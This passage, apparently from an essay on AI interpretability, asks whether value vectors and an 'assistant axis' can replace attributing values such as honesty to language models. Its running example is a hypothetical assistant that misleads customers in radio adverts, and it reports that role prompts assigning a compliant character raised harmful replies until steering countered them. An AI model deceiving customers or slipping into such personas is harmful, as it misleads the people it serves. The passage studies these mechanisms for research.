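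The assistant axis helps researchers check whether a change of task has changed the persona. If the invented assistant misled customers only in radio adverts, they could see whether its activity was further from the assistant end when it wrote adverts than when it did other tasks. Lu and colleagues found that models stayed near that end in conversations about coding and writing, and moved away from it when simulated users discussed emotional problems or pressed them about their own awareness. The user's latest message accounted for 53–77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. A model's character therefore seems to depend more on the user's latest message than on where the earlier conversation had taken it.

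Lu and colleagues also tested whether keeping a model in its assistant persona would prevent harmful responses. Whenever the model's activity along the axis fell below a typical level, they raised it to that level. When prompts assigned the model a character likely to comply with harmful requests, this reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of ability. A plausible explanation is that the assistant persona is averse to harm and the intervention kept the model writing as that persona. This explanation attributes a value to the persona and uses the mechanism to explain when the model writes as that persona.

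### Whether value vectors presuppose values

GPT-4o-mini sorted the answers for Han and colleagues after reading a definition of each value. For *BACH-V*, GPT-4o wrote sentences that had to contain the value's name, and scored every word of the models' comments on them for its relevance to that value. Someone could therefore argue that mechanistic accounts will never make value attributions unnecessary:

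1. Researchers find value vectors by sorting or scoring text with value words.
2. Without those words, they would not have picked out these directions.
3. An account that depends on value words can't replace explanations that use them.
4. So accounts based on value vectors can't replace value attributions.

The second step is probably true, but the third rests on a confusion between needing a word to discover something and needing it to explain something. Wine tasters call a bottle corked if it smells musty. Chemists compared corked wine with sound wine and found that the main cause of the smell was a compound called TCA. They needed the tasters to tell them which bottles to compare, but chemists can now measure TCA in a wine that nobody has tasted and explain how it got there without using the word "corked".

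The first step is also weaker than it looks, because the value words describe the text rather than the model. A researcher can use a label such as "This answer expresses achievement" to sort answers without attributing a value to the model, since the label could also be true of a paragraph that someone copied from a self-help book. A mechanistic account could likewise describe drafts as "honest" without saying that the assistant values honesty.

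A mechanistic explanation might also need the attribution to predict behaviour in new cases. Suppose researchers give a colleague one of the vectors from Qwen2.5-7B, a list of 3,584 numbers, without telling her that they call it the honesty vector. She measures the invented assistant's activity along the vector in adverts and e-mails, and learns how this affects what the assistant writes. She then predicts what it will do with a press release. If her predictions are as accurate as those of a colleague who thinks that the assistant values honesty, the mechanistic explanation doesn't need the attribution. If they are less accurate, the attribution contains information that her account lacks about which new cases resemble the old ones.

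Using value words to search for mechanisms may also lead researchers to mislabel what they find. An assistant that avoids falsehoods only when a document contradicts them would still give some answers that are more honest than others. Sorting its answers by honesty would produce a vector, and steering along it might well make the assistant's adverts more accurate, so researchers could mistake faithfulness to documents for honesty. To catch this mistake, they could also sort the answers by faithfulness to documents and compare the two vectors on cases where the document is wrong.

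Some methods rely less on such labels. Lu and colleagues chose the roles but did not label which ones resembled an assistant. Their procedure found the main direction of variation, and they interpreted it afterwards by looking at the roles at each end. If a similar procedure, applied to a model's ordinary choices, found a direction that people recognised as honesty, it would be harder to argue that the researchers had introduced it.

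### One mechanism or several

Saying that the invented assistant values honesty suggests that its internal processing has something in common when it writes adverts, e-mails and code comments. There is some evidence that models reuse directions across tasks. The value vectors in Qwen2.5-7B worked in five languages, and the *BACH-V* probes carried over from general remarks to decisions. Berg and Kaiser also cite work by Oscar Gilg and colleagues (2026), who found a direction that predicts a model's choices across tasks and personas and can be used to control those choices. That direction represents preference in general. If the assistant has one, its honesty might be whatever makes false drafts score lower along that direction.

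Other results suggest that the mechanisms are spread out. Bianco and Shiller found that the effect of pain and pleasure on choice was distributed over many attention heads, the parts of a network that carry information from one token to another. Value vectors also draw on thousands of units. But many parts can make up one mechanism. An assistant would have several mechanisms for avoiding falsehood if one direction kept it from writing falsehoods in adverts and an unrelated direction did so in e-mails, even if each involved only a few units.

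If a single direction in the model's activations produces the behaviour in every task, there is a strong case for reducing the value to that direction. Citing the direction would also be more precise than citing the value, because researchers can measure the direction's strength before the assistant has written anything.

Several mechanisms could be separate habits, or they could back one another up. The value would provide a program explanation only if they back one another up.

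To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would have to remove the direction they found in adverts and see whether the assistant starts to mislead customers in e-mails too. Adding a vector isn't enough, since a strong one might activate several mechanisms at once. If the assistant remains truthful even in adverts after the removal, a second mechanism may have taken over, or the researchers may not have removed enough. When Lu and colleagues kept models in character, they had to intervene at several stages of processing at once to get a useful effect. Similarly, if researchers remove an honesty direction at only one stage, the model might rebuild it at the next. They would have to rule this out before concluding that the assistant has a second way of being honest.
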